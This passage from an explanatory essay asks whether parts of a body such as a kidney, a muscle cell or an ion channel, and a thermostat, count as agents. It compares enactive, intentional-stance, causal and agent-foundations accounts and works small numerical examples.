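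- Open-endedness is the ability to change which variables, sensors and actions matter to the system in the first place.

López-Díaz and Gershenson warn against treating the features on this list as successive steps, because a system can have some without the others. A virus evolves, but it doesn't regenerate anything outside a host. Chemists have made polymer bubbles that grow and multiply with some heritable variation, but López-Díaz and Gershenson don't count those as agents either.

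López-Díaz and Gershenson place Barandiaran and colleagues among the researchers who equate agency with goal-directedness or adaptive self-stabilisation, and they object that flames and thermostats can be stable too. This seems unfair, since Barandiaran and colleagues already require the norm to come from the system. López-Díaz and Gershenson do add a requirement that agents anticipate, but it is unclear how strict this is. They count using present states and traces of the past to bias what happens next as anticipation, and almost any cell that regulates itself might do that.

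López-Díaz and Gershenson take a compromise position on nested blankets. They first identify a living organisation by its closure, then use blankets to describe it. They build on a 2022 proposal by Kiverstein, one of Kirchhoff's co-authors from 2018, in which each component process has its own blanket. One process enables another when its active states help to maintain the sensory states that the other needs. When two processes enable each other, they sustain each other. The blankets around these processes overlap, and a blanket matters only if experiments show that its process senses, controls and helps to maintain the rest. López-Díaz and Gershenson concede that they have no general method for finding such blankets, and that the link between these blankets and the agency of a whole organism is still unclear.

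They also propose ways to measure closure. One index concerns "interpreters", the parts that turn a signal into a response:

index = total weight of the interpreters that the system makes and needs / total weight of all its interpreters

The weights reflect how much each part matters to the system's survival. A thermostat scores 0 because a factory made all its parts. A muscle cell scores 1 if we count its stretch sensors, calcium channels and contractile filaments, since it makes them all. But the kidney's salt loop would also score 1 if we drew the boundary around the kidney, because kidney cells make its parts. So we can't use the index to decide whether the kidney or the body is the agent. López-Díaz and Gershenson treat every claim of closure as relative to a chosen scale and call their measures preliminary. To test a claim, they would interrupt a constraint, see whether the system restores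 it, and repeat the test with other boundaries.

### Does agency need self-production, or only life?

Barandiaran and colleagues hold that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, points out that their three conditions for agency don't include being alive, and applies the enactive approach to groups and to people combined with machines. López-Díaz and Gershenson accept non-living agents in principle. They exclude a language model on its own because people provide its hardware, energy and sensors, but they think it could be part of a larger system that maintains itself.

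Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, separate two problems that the enactive view joins: how a system sets its own boundary and how it initiates an act. In their view, a system initiates an act when the cause arises inside the system instead of being triggered from outside. This requires a boundary, but the system need not have made it. If they are right, whether something produces itself is a poor test of whether it acts.

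Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, tries to keep acting tied to self-maintenance. A whispered word carries about a billionth of a joule of sound energy, yet it can send millions of people travelling to another country. Pushing their bodies there would take at least a billion joules. Barandiaran thinks this difference calls for a special kind of causation, found in systems that maintain themselves far from equilibrium, in which norms replace laws and goals replace equilibria. But a thermostat's weak current can start a boiler in the same way. The difference in energy shows that the energy for the effect comes from within the system, but leaves open whether the system must also build itself.

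A strict requirement of self-production is hard to defend because some people depend on machines. Someone on dialysis relies on a constraint that her body no longer produces, but she is no less an agent. A hunger striker deliberately acts against the maintenance of his own body. Barandiaran and colleagues can still count him as an agent, because they allow norms that belong to psychological or cultural forms of life, and his commitments may sustain one another as enzymes and membranes do. But "self-production" then covers much more than rebuilding a body, and it becomes harder to say what it excludes.

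Self-production works better as an account of whose norm a system follows. If a system falls apart unless it does certain things, those things are good for it in a plain sense, whether or not a designer or observer says so. That is a reason to call some goals the system's own, but a weaker reason to deny that systems that don't produce themselves can act.

### The verdict on the five cases

The table applies Barandiaran and colleagues' definition together with closure of constraints.

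| Case | Rebuilds the constraints it depends on | Regulates its exchanges | Whose norm | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human body | Yes | Yes | Its own | Yes |
| Kidney | Only as part of the body | Yes | Mostly the body's | No |
| Kidney muscle cell | Yes | Yes | Its own for its upkeep, largely the body's for wall tension | Yes, at least in its upkeep |
| Ion-channel protein | No | No | None | No |
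| Household thermostat | No | Yes | Its owner's | No |

Under this definition, the body and the cell are agents but the organ, which is between them in size, isn't, so agency can't be inferred from size. The muscle cell is an agent when it pumps ions to keep itself intact. When it contracts against the blood pressure, both the cell and the body may benefit, and the definition doesn't specify how much of the contraction to attribute to each.

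Under López-Díaz and Gershenson's stricter test, whether the muscle cell is an agent would remain undecided until someone showed that it anticipates anything. They are also cautious about multicellular bodies, because most work on closure has concerned single cells. To count as an agent in addition to its cells, a body would have to regenerate constraints and follow a norm of its own, and its regulation would have to go beyond what its cells do as agents. The human body is a strong candidate because no single cell controls its arterial pressure and it survives the death of billions of its cells every day.

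## The view that a part is an agent when that description predicts it best

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that it makes sense to treat a system as an agent when assuming it has beliefs and desires predicts its behaviour better than the alternatives do. He called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance, and prediction from physics the physical stance. A person playing chess against a computer could in principle work out its next move from the physics of its circuits, but it is much quicker to assume that the computer wants to win and look for its best move. The enactive tradition treats whether a system builds and maintains itself as decisive, but on Dennett's view this matters only if it helps with prediction.

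*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses some of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws give the whole path. A thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "if the room is colder than the setting, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room close to the setting". A mechanical description of the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays go, would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts the network's moves well. The network can play strongly without searching through future moves, so this view doesn't require the model of the future that Kirchhoff and colleagues ask for.

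### Nine returns out of ten

Suppose an experimenter disturbs a part ten times, and it returns to its set point nine times. On the goal hypothesis, the part is trying to return and succeeds with probability 0.9 each time. On the chance hypothesis, it returns with probability 0.5. The probability of nine returns and one failure, in the order in which they happened, is

- goal: 0.9⁹ × 0.1 ≈ 0.0387
- chance: 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098

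The evidence therefore favours the goal by about 40 to 1. By Bayes' rule, we multiply this ratio by the odds we gave before the experiment. Someone who started with even odds should now be about 98% confident in the goal. Someone who started at 100 to 1 against it should still think chance the more likely explanation, by about 2.5 to 1.

But it is easy to predict better than chance. A third hypothesis is that the part follows a fixed rule, "when pushed one way, push back", which works nine times out of ten. This rule also gives the results a probability of 0.0387, so they don't favor the goal over the rule. The same problem arises with the thermostat. If the goal and the rule always predict the same thing, a thousand more disturbances of the same kind will leave the odds between them unchanged.

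One way to break the tie is to prefer the shorter description. A common method halves a hypothesis's initial weight for every extra bit needed to write it down, so a goal that takes three fewer bits than the rule starts with an advantage of 8 to 1. For a thermostat, the difference in length is small and could favour either hypothesis. Testing the part in a situation where the hypotheses make different predictions is more informative. If the experimenter blocks the part's usual way of returning, a part that follows the rule might return only by chance, say half the time, while one that can pursue its goal by another route might still return nine times out of ten. Three returns in a row would then favour the goal by about 6 to 1. Experiments in which tissues reach their usual result by an unusual route are therefore more informative than repeated demonstrations of a familiar reflex.

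### Agents and devices on a grid

Orseau and colleagues turn this comparison into a general method. They call a system a device if they describe it directly by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent if they describe it by a goal that its outputs serve. They give agents and devices equal odds at the start, so the probability that a system is an agent is

P(agent | behaviour) = M(agent) / (M(agent) + M(device))

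M(agent) is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the goals under consideration, and M(device) is the same average over all the rules. Averaging prevents the device description from scoring higher just because there are so many rules. Some rule will fit almost any behaviour, but with trillions of rules, each one has very little weight in the average. Agents can make mistakes, since they choose a best action only with a certain probability.

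In the test, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device responds only to its last move and what is directly in front of it, which still allows more than 10¹⁴ different rules. An agent has the goal of reaching one particular balloon. The odds below follow from the probabilities Orseau and colleagues report.

| Behaviour | Better description | Odds in its favour |
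|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Going straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent | Nearly 100,000 to 1 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The method finds the better of two kinds of description, but both may be poor. For example, assigning each of the four moves a probability of one quarter would predict the random walk about 20 times better than the device description does.

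The result also depends on which goals the observer considers. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned and went to another. If an agent could have only one goal throughout, the device description won by about a trillion to one. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the agent description won by an even larger margin for the same path. Likewise, a triangle that runs in circles looks like a device partly because none of the four goals was to run in circles.

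The method also assumes that we already know which system we are studying. Biehl explains that it takes a series of actions to reveal a goal, so we have to be able to identify the same system over time. In the simulation called the Game of Life, small patterns called gliders move across a grid of squares. If two gliders collide and one comes out, it is unclear which glider's history it continues. Dividing cells raise a similar question.

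### A goal for every behaviour

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, look for every combination of goals and beliefs that would make a system's behaviour optimal. They describe a system by the probability of each output after any history of inputs and outputs. They connect it to an imaginary environment that responds to its outputs and sometimes produces a success, which the system can't observe directly. If the system's actual behaviour makes at least one success as likely as possible, we can consistently say that it believes it is in that environment and wants to succeed there. This test doesn't depend on the real environment, so the beliefs can be wildly false.

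With so much freedom, every system has at least one such interpretation. McGregor and colleagues also prove that any deterministic behaviour is the only optimal one in some imaginary environment. The proof uses an environment in which the system can no longer succeed once it departs from its actual behaviour. A rock rolling down a hill would be the ideal agent in a world where it had to roll in exactly that way. Being optimal for some goal therefore can't distinguish agents from anything else, which McGregor and colleagues present as a challenge for Orseau's approach. Orseau's method has a partial defence if it gives less weight to goals with longer descriptions, because "do exactly this, then exactly that" is long when written out in full. McGregor and colleagues concede that their own framework provides no way to judge which interpretations are better.

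Their work also shows that we can't infer a part's beliefs from its behaviour alone. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of succeeding on its first move. If it succeeds, it ends up in place X, where action A would bring another success. If it fails, it ends up in place Y, where only action B brings success. It can't tell X and Y apart. Its best plan is to choose B, since in X it has already succeeded and has nothing more to gain. Anyone who looks only at this choice would conclude that the system believes it is in Y, although there is a 90% chance that it is in X. For some systems with too little memory, no interpretation stays consistent over time, not even an odd one like this. That could matter for cells and proteins, which may retain little of their past.

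*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) gives a stricter test that takes a system's internal states into account. It starts with a decision problem in which some facts are hidden, then checks whether the system's internal states can stand for beliefs about those facts and whether its actions are the best ones given those beliefs. It doesn't compare how well different descriptions predict behaviour. The test rules out some interpretations that fit only the behaviour, but someone still has to choose the decision problem.

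### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Discovering Agents* that a method like Orseau's could misclassify a rock as an agent if the rock happened to block a pipe as well as a purpose-made plug, because the method is based only on what a system actually does. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy, the rule by which it chooses what to do, if its actions had different effects. The rock is not an agent under this definition because it wouldn't change if the pipe were too wide for it to block.

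They explain their test with a mouse standing in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. By going right, the mouse gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and by going left, with probability 0.30. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, these numbers swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will go left. It will also go left if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually ends up on the opposite side from the one it chose.

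An ordinary causal graph of this situation has an arrow from the mouse's choice to its position and another from its position to getting the cheese. Kenton and colleagues add a mechanism variable for each of these, which sets how it depends on whatever comes before it:

| Ordinary variable | Mechanism variable |
|---|---|
| The mouse's choice | The rule by which it chooses |
| Its position | How slippery the ice is |
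| Whether it gets the cheese | Where the cheese tends to be |

To find the arrows between mechanisms, an experimenter changes one mechanism, holds all but one of the others fixed, and checks whether that one responds. The mouse's rule for choosing responds to changes in the ice and in where the cheese tends to be. These arrows point the opposite way from the ordinary ones, in which the mouse's choice affects whether it gets the cheese.

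Two further interventions separate goals from means. If the mouse gets cheese regardless of where it ends up, it no longer has a reason to adapt to the ice, so its position was only a means. The cheese has no further effects in the graph that could explain why the mouse wants it, so the method labels it a goal. If the experimenter carries the mouse to a random square whatever it chooses, its decision rule stops responding to either change, which confirms that it had been adapting for the sake of the consequences. The experimenter keeps each change in place over many trials, because the mouse has to be able to learn about it and a single surprise trial would not allow that.

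Kenton and colleagues prove that their method finds the correct graph under certain assumptions. For example, agents must always choose their best option, and experimenters must be able to make each variable depend on its causes in any way they like. Experiments on living tissue can only roughly meet these conditions.

To apply the test to a thermostat, suppose someone replaces the boiler it controls with a cooler. When the room gets too cold, the thermostat switches the cooler on and makes the room colder. It doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. The test would probably classify AlphaGo's network the same way. If the rules of go changed so that the player with less territory won, the finished network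 would keep playing for more territory unless someone retrained it. On Orseau's test, the unchanged network is clearly an agent.

### The kidney over seconds, weeks and generations

Kenton and colleagues don't discuss kidneys, but the thermostat example suggests how to apply the test to one. Whether a kidney counts as an agent depends on how much time we give it to adapt.

Over a few seconds, the kidney's reflexes almost certainly fail the test. Suppose an experimenter connects a kidney to a pump that speeds up whenever the small arteries narrow. A rise in pressure would stretch the artery walls and make them contract, which would speed up the pump and stretch the walls even more. As far as anyone knows, nothing in the reflex would reverse the response. An experimenter could test a single muscle cell with a motor that stretches it further each time it contracts. If, after some hours or days,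 the cell began to relax when stretched, it would pass.

The kidney is a better candidate for agency during growth. In Fankhauser's newts, the cells were unusually large, so each one added more than usual to the width of a kidney tubule. The growth process used fewer cells, which looks like a change of policy in response to a change in what an action does. But larger cells might end up in smaller numbers for some other reason, such as crowding. To rule this out, experimenters would have to make the tubule's width independent of the number of cells and see whether the number still fell. When surgeons remove one of a person's kidneys, the other grows, but this is weaker evidence because a fixed rule to grow under a heavier load would have the same result.

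Over many generations, the kidney passes the test in the same way as the thermostat does when its designers are included. If narrowing an artery increased the flow through it, natural selection would favour animals whose arteries widened under pressure. If steady blood flow made no difference to survival or reproduction, selection would no longer maintain the reflex. By the method for separating goals from means, steady flow is therefore a means to reproduction, as the mouse's position is a means to the cheese. It would be odd to call reproduction the kidney's own goal. The ion channel also passes at this scale, because natural selection shaped it too, and even the rock in the pipe would pass if a plumber had chosen it for its size. Including the process that created a part makes the test far too easy if the question is whether the part itself is an agent.

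### Is agency relative to an observer?

Whether a part passes these tests depends on the observer's choices of goals, variables and time scale. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is unavoidable. They divide Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of agency into four conditions and argue that each depends on a choice, which they call arbitrary. Together, the choices make up a reference frame:

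- The boundary can go in several places. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
- Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables the observer includes.
- A system's goal isn't fixed by its behaviour. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C can be said to have the goal of setting it to 20 °C.
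- Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change. A thermostat's output changes with the temperature, but its rule stays the same.

Abel and colleagues argue this philosophically and leave a formal proof for later work. Kenton and colleagues' work already supports the claim about causal variables, though whether boundaries are relative to a model is a separate question. If we leave survival and reproduction out of the kidney's causal graph, their method will label steady blood flow a goal instead of a means.

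The choice of variables can change the number of agents. Kenton and colleagues describe a learning program in which an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" predicts how much reward each will bring. With all the variables in the graph, they find two agents, since the actor aims for a high score from the critic and the critic aims for accurate predictions. With fewer variables, they find a single agent that seeks reward, and they accept both graphs as accurate. In another example, a person and a robot share a goal, and the method wrongly merges them into one agent. It would presumably do the same to the cells of a body if they all shared a goal, so it can't yet show whether such cells are separate agents.

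A defender of the predictive view can reply that relative facts are still facts. A train's speed depends on the frame of reference, but two people who use the same frame will measure the same speed. Likewise, once two observers agree on which behaviour to predict, which descriptions to compare and how to measure their length, there is a fact about which description compresses the behaviour best, and either observer could be wrong about it. The agreement also matters less as evidence accumulates. Orseau and colleagues point out that an observer's initial bias soon fades when a system's behaviour is computable and the observer considers every computable rule. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that one could choose between frames by how well they predict.

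This reply works best when the descriptions make different predictions. When they make the same predictions, we can choose between them only by length, and there is a limit to how much shorter the agent description can be. Any agent description can become a device description if we add a program that works out the best actions for a given goal. The program is the same for every goal, so the description grows by at most the program's length, however complicated the behaviour. But the resulting "device" contains a goal and a procedure for pursuing it, so it seems to be an agent even though we call it a device. The dependence on how we measure length is more troubling for the thermostat, because a small change in the measure could change whether it counts as an agent.

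### Criteria within a chosen layer

Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, builds this relativity into the definition of an agent. We first choose a layer of description, which includes the variables to keep, the actions a system can afford, what counts as outside it, and how far ahead to look. Within that layer, a system is an agent if it meets three criteria:

- **It can keep going.** There is a set of safe states, and in each of them the system can afford an action whose every possible outcome is another state in the set.
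- **It behaves like a stable object.** We start from a large-scale state, with the hidden details set at random, and see which large-scale state most often follows. If we start again from that state, it should lead back to itself.
- **Its actions make a difference outside.** Tsiokos measures this by how much information the choice of actions can carry to the later state of the surroundings. Two actions that reliably lead to two different outcomes provide one bit.

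Tsiokos tested these criteria in a small simulation of something that moves around a ring, suffers damage, and pays for repairs from a limited budget. One version had 64 safe states, and removing the ability to repair left none. The stability results are harder to interpret. In one comparison, every large-scale state was unstable without repair and none was unstable with it. But in another, a third of the states were unstable when repair was reliable and none when it was unreliable. Tsiokos also sets no cut-off for how stable a system has to be.

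One of the simulations shows how a false positive can arise. In it, a clock controls what happens outside the system, and the system's actions have no effect. If we mistake the clock for a choice made by the system, the system appears to have one bit of control when it has none. We would make a similar mistake about a kidney if we counted changes that the brain imposes through the nerves as the kidney's own actions.

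These criteria don't require a goal. A thermostat's switch has two positions that lead to different temperatures, so it can provide up to one bit whether the thermostat regulates the room well, badly or not at all. Tsiokos also takes the available actions as given and makes no claims about real organisms. The criteria are therefore better suited to checking whether a part can affect what happens than to deciding whether it is pursuing a goal.

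### The verdict on the five cases

Kenton and colleagues give the causal verdicts on people and thermostats, and Orseau and colleagues call the thermostat's two descriptions comparably simple. We filled in the other entries by extending their reasoning. The last column leaves out the processes that created each system, because all five systems would pass if we included them.

| Case | Does a goal describe its behaviour better than a short rule? | Would it adapt if its actions had different effects? |
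|---|---|---|
| Human body | Yes | Yes |
| Kidney | About equally well for blood flow | Not within seconds, perhaps during growth |
| Kidney muscle cell | About equally well for wall tension | Probably not within seconds, otherwise unknown |
| Ion-channel protein | No | No |
| Household thermostat | About equally well | No |

The human body passes the test because of what the whole person can learn. With a lot of practice, people can learn to ride a bicycle whose front wheel turns the opposite way from the handlebars. The reflex that steadies their arterial pressure probably couldn't learn to reverse its response in the same way, so one body can be an agent in some of what it does and more like a thermostat in the rest.

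The ion channel is the easiest part to rule out as an agent, because "open when stretched" already describes what it does and giving it a goal wouldn't improve the prediction. Whether to describe the kidney as an agent depends on what we want to predict. A doctor can predict how blood flow will change in the next minute just as well by treating the kidney as a set of reflexes. But a biologist who wants to predict how a newt's kidney will develop when its cells are giant may do better to start from the tubule's usual width and ask how the cells could still produce it.

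## How agent foundations builds agents out of subagents

The views so far concern whether the parts of a given system are agents. Researchers in agent foundations tend instead to start with several agents, combine them, and ask whether the combination behaves like one agent. They describe an agent by its options, preferences or predictions, so they don't need a membrane or a Markov blanket.

### Options instead of boundaries

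Scott Garrabrant introduced Cartesian frames in 2020 as a way to describe an agent by what it could do. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, take it as basic that an agent can freely choose from a set of available actions. A frame consists of the agent's options, the environment's options, and a rule that gives the resulting world for each pair:

a · e = w

If there are only a few options, we can write the rule as a table with a row for each of the agent's options and a column for each of the environment's options.

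In a simple example, a body has a heart that can beat fast or slowly and a kidney that can keep water or release it. An injury may or may not make the body bleed. A fast heart and keeping water each raise arterial pressure by one step, and bleeding lowers it by one. The entries below show how many steps the pressure is above or below its usual level.

| The body's options | No bleeding | Bleeding |
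|---|---|---|
| Fast heart, keep water | 2 | 1 |
| Fast heart, release water | 1 | 0 |
| Slow heart, keep water | 1 | 0 |
| Slow heart, release water | 0 | −1 |

An agent can ensure an outcome if at least one row contains only that outcome. With a fast heart and retained water, the pressure is 1 or 2, so the body can ensure that it is at least 1. But it can't ensure that the pressure is 0, because every row with a 0 also contains another number.

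The body can do better if it senses the bleeding before it acts. In a Cartesian frame, sensing adds rows. One of the new rows is "slow heart, and keep water only when bleeding", which gives 0 in both columns and acts as a feedback loop. Garrabrant calls a fact observable if, for any two options the agent has, it also has the option of taking one when the fact holds and the other when it doesn't, so the definition of an agent doesn't need to include sensors.

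The middle two rows of the table are identical because the table records only the pressure, not whether the heart or the kidney raised it. The theory treats identical rows as a single option. If the table also recorded what each part did, the rows would differ and count as separate options, so the number of options depends on how finely we describe the world.

### A member of a team, or the whole after a commitment

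Now let the kidney be the agent. The heart then belongs to the environment, and the number of columns doubles.

| The kidney's options | Fast heart, no bleeding | Fast heart, bleeding | Slow heart, no bleeding | Slow heart, bleeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep water | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Release water | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

In Garrabrant's terms, the kidney in this table is a multiplicative subagent of the body. Each of the body's four options combines one of the kidney's two options with one of the heart's two. His own example is a football player, whose environment includes the rest of the team.

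An additive subagent is the whole agent after it has ruled out some of its options. If the body commits to a slow heart, only the bottom two rows of its table remain.

| Options after the commitment | No bleeding | Bleeding |
|---|---|---|
| Slow heart, keep water | 1 | 0 |
| Slow heart, release water | 0 | −1 |

The kidney and the committed body both choose whether to keep or release water, but only the committed body can ensure that the pressure is 0 or 1, which it does by keeping water. If the kidney keeps water, a fast heartbeat may raise the pressure to 2, and if it releases water, a slow heartbeat and bleeding may lower the pressure to −1.

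An additive subagent is the same agent with fewer options, like someone who has promised to carry an umbrella, so it isn't a part in the ordinary sense. Garrabrant's general definition, which *Cartesian Frames Definitions* gives in several equivalent forms, covers both kinds of subagent. Roughly, one agent is a subagent of another if its choice, together with some further circumstances, determines which option the other agent takes. Garrabrant proves that we can reach any subagent in two steps, by having the larger agent make a commitment and then picking one member of the resulting team. For example, a group of children commits to playing football instead of baseball, and each child is then a member of the football team.

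Any part with options counts as a subagent under this definition. An ion channel can be open or closed, and a thermostat can switch a boiler on or off. We could also write a table for the atmosphere, which can trap sunlight or let it escape. Any combination of parts can form a team, so a body with five parts contains 30 smaller teams, counting the single parts. One of them might consist of the left kidney and the tongue. If we swap the rows and columns of the body's table, the bleeding becomes the agent and the body becomes its environment.

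This is a problem only if we use the theory to detect agents, which Garrabrant didn't design it to do. It describes what an agent could do, not what it wants or actually does. Whoever gives the kidney more than one row in the table has already decided that it has a choice. A physiologist might object that pressure and salt determine how the kidney responds. She would put them in the columns and leave the kidney with a single row, its fixed reflex. The disagreement about whether the kidney is an agent is then about how many rows it has, which the mathematics can't settle.

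### A committee in which everyone has a veto

Preferences are a more demanding starting point. Economists usually describe an agent's preferences with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that the agent always prefers the outcome with the higher number. One argument for doing so is that inconsistent preferences can lose an agent money. Someone who would pay a little to swap A for B, B for C and C for A could keep trading until the money ran out.

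*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes a committee that makes a change only if no member objects. The committee avoids this loss but has no utility function of its own. The scores below come from the sequel, *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), by Wentworth and a co-author. David and John are sharing a pizza, and a higher score means they like it more.

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cheese | 0 | 0 |
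| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Whenever someone offers John and David a different pizza in exchange for theirs, they accept only if both prefer the new one. They would swap mushroom for pepperoni. They would never swap mushroom for anchovy, because John objects, or anchovy for mushroom, because David does. For the same reasons, they would never swap pepperoni for anchovy or anchovy for pepperoni.

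Nobody can exploit this committee. Every swap it accepts raises both scores, so no series of swaps can bring it back to where it started. But no single utility function fits its choices. The committee won't swap mushroom for anchovy or anchovy for mushroom, so a utility function would have to give the two equal numbers. The same is true of anchovy and pepperoni. Mushroom and pepperoni would then have equal numbers too, yet the committee prefers pepperoni.

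Wentworth argued that a committee can reproduce any preferences that don't run in a circle, if there are finitely many options. Each member ranks all the options, and the committee prefers one option to another only when every member ranks it higher. In mathematics, the order dimension of the preferences is the smallest number of members needed to reproduce them, which is two in the pizza example.

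The argument also covers preferences that depend on the past. Suppose a traveller prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. These preferences become consistent if we treat "New York after Washington" and "New York after Philadelphia" as separate states. The traveller can't move directly between those two states and so has no preference between them. A committee can represent this kind of missing preference. Wentworth's main example is a financial market, where the same prices can occur with different distributions of wealth among the traders, and the traders never spontaneously agree to redistribute that wealth.

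He suggested that people may work like this too. If someone could read preferences from a complete map of a brain, he would bet that they would find several negotiating optimisers rather than one.

But showing that a committee could produce someone's choices doesn't show that there is a committee. Suppose a third friend joins David and John. Like them, she ranks sausage first and cheese last, and in between she ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. Her veto never changes anything, because David or John already blocks every swap she would block. Nobody could tell from the committee's choices whether it has two members or three. A single person might also refuse to swap in either direction, perhaps because he knows too little about the options to compare them.

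### Why the members might give up their vetoes

In the sequel, Wentworth explains that another researcher convinced him that the committee wastes opportunities. Suppose David and John are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy. If they have mushroom, someone will offer them anchovy, and if they have anchovy, someone will offer them pepperoni. Because either can veto a trade, they always keep what they have. David's average score is (1 + 3) / 2 = 2, and John's is (2 + 1) / 2 = 1.5.

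Before they know which pizza they will get, they could agree to give up both vetoes. They would then get anchovy half the time and pepperoni the other half. David's average would rise to (3 + 2) / 2 = 2.5 and John's to (1 + 3) / 2 = 2. Both gain because pepperoni replaces mushroom, while anchovy remains as common as before.

This simple agreement doesn't always work. If they start with anchovy three quarters of the time, David's average falls from 2.5 to 2.25, because he gives up anchovy too often. Wentworth and his co-author solve this by adding chance to the contract. If David gives up his veto with probability one third, anchovy stays as common as it was, pepperoni again replaces mushroom, and each of them gains a quarter of a point.

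They argue that such a gain is available whenever a group prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either A or B. If no three options are related in this way, the group already has a utility function. We can construct it by putting options with no preference between them into the same class, then numbering the classes from least to most preferred. The pizza example in the 2019 essay had only plain, mushroom, pepperoni, and mushroom with pepperoni. No three of these are related in this way, so a utility function that scores mushroom and pepperoni equally fits the example after all.

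If this is right, a committee whose members can make binding agreements should end up acting like one agent with one utility function. Wentworth and his co-author present the argument as an intuitive sketch. It assumes David and John expect the same offers, since otherwise they might not find odds that suit them both. It also assumes they look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, which is odd unless something else sets the terms in advance, such as a designer or evolution. Cells, for example, can't sign contracts, but natural selection could favour bodies whose cells don't block changes that benefit them all on average.

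A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* objects that an agent can avoid the waste without completing its preferences if it follows what the commenter calls the Caprice Rule. Under this rule, an agent that has mushroom will accept anchovy if it can see that it will be offered pepperoni next. It has no preference between mushroom and anchovy, so accepting doesn't leave it worse off by its own standards, and it can't finish with something worse than it could have had. It therefore has nothing to gain from a contract, and it still has no utility function.

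The objection works for a single agent that has gaps in its preferences. It doesn't work for David and John, because John does prefer mushroom to anchovy and will use his veto unless he gets something in return. Whether the gaps should disappear depends on whether the agent contains separate members with vetoes, and we can't learn that from its preferences alone.

### Pooling probabilities

In active inference, a set point is a prediction that the agent makes come true. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, adopt this idea and represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. The more probable an outcome is in the agent's distribution, the more the agent favours it. To combine several agents into one, they use logarithmic pooling:

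P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z

Here P₁ to Pₙ are the members' distributions. The weights β₁ to βₙ add up to 1 and represent each member's influence, and dividing by Z makes the final probabilities add up to 1. The name comes from taking logarithms, which turns the product into a weighted average of log probabilities. A member that gives an outcome a probability close to zero has something like a veto over it, because the near-zero factor pulls the whole product down.

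Suppose two parts of a body, A and B, both favour steady pressure. A tolerates high pressure better than low, and B does the reverse. With equal weights, the pooled probability of each outcome is the square root of the product of A's and B's probabilities for it, divided by the normalizing constant Z = 0.96.

| | Steady | High | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part A | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Part B | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
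| Logarithmic pool | 0.9375 | 0.03125 | 0.03125 |
| Ordinary average | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Lee and colleagues measure a member's satisfaction as the average logarithm of the probability that its own distribution gives to the outcome. Part A scores −0.358 when it acts alone and −0.318 in the logarithmic pool, so it gains 0.040, and by symmetry part B gains the same amount. Both benefit because the pool makes the outcome they agree on more likely.

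They also give a formula for the gain:

gain = entropy of the member − entropy of the pool − D[pool ‖ member]

For part A this is 0.358 − 0.277 − 0.041 = 0.040. A member gains only if the pool is less spread out than the member's own distribution by more than the divergence D between the two.

With the ordinary average, each member loses about 0.09. Averaging is like picking a member at random and letting it decide everything. Lee and colleagues prove that under averaging, no member can gain unless another loses.

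Logarithmic pooling can't benefit everyone either if there are only two outcomes, because the pooled probability of each outcome lies between the members' own probabilities. If two members both favour steady pressure, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the pooled probability falls between those, and the member with 0.9 loses. If they favour different outcomes, both lose. With three or more outcomes, there are groups of every size in which everyone gains, but for some sets of agents no choice of positive weights makes them all better off.

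A part can also gain from joining a whole while one of its own parts loses. Suppose part A consists of two equally weighted subagents, with probabilities of (0.474, 0.474, 0.053) and (0.989, 0.010, 0.001) for steady, high and low pressure. Pooling them gives exactly part A's distribution. When part A joins part B, it gains 0.040, but the subagent that was almost certain of steady pressure loses about 0.30, because high and low pressure are now much more likely than it wants. Lee and colleagues prove that such cases exist in general. They also prove that replacing an agent with subagents that pool to its distribution leaves the larger pool unchanged, as long as the subagents split its weight between them. As with Friston's coarse-graining, the whole doesn't depend on what is inside part A.

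### One agent, many possible subagents

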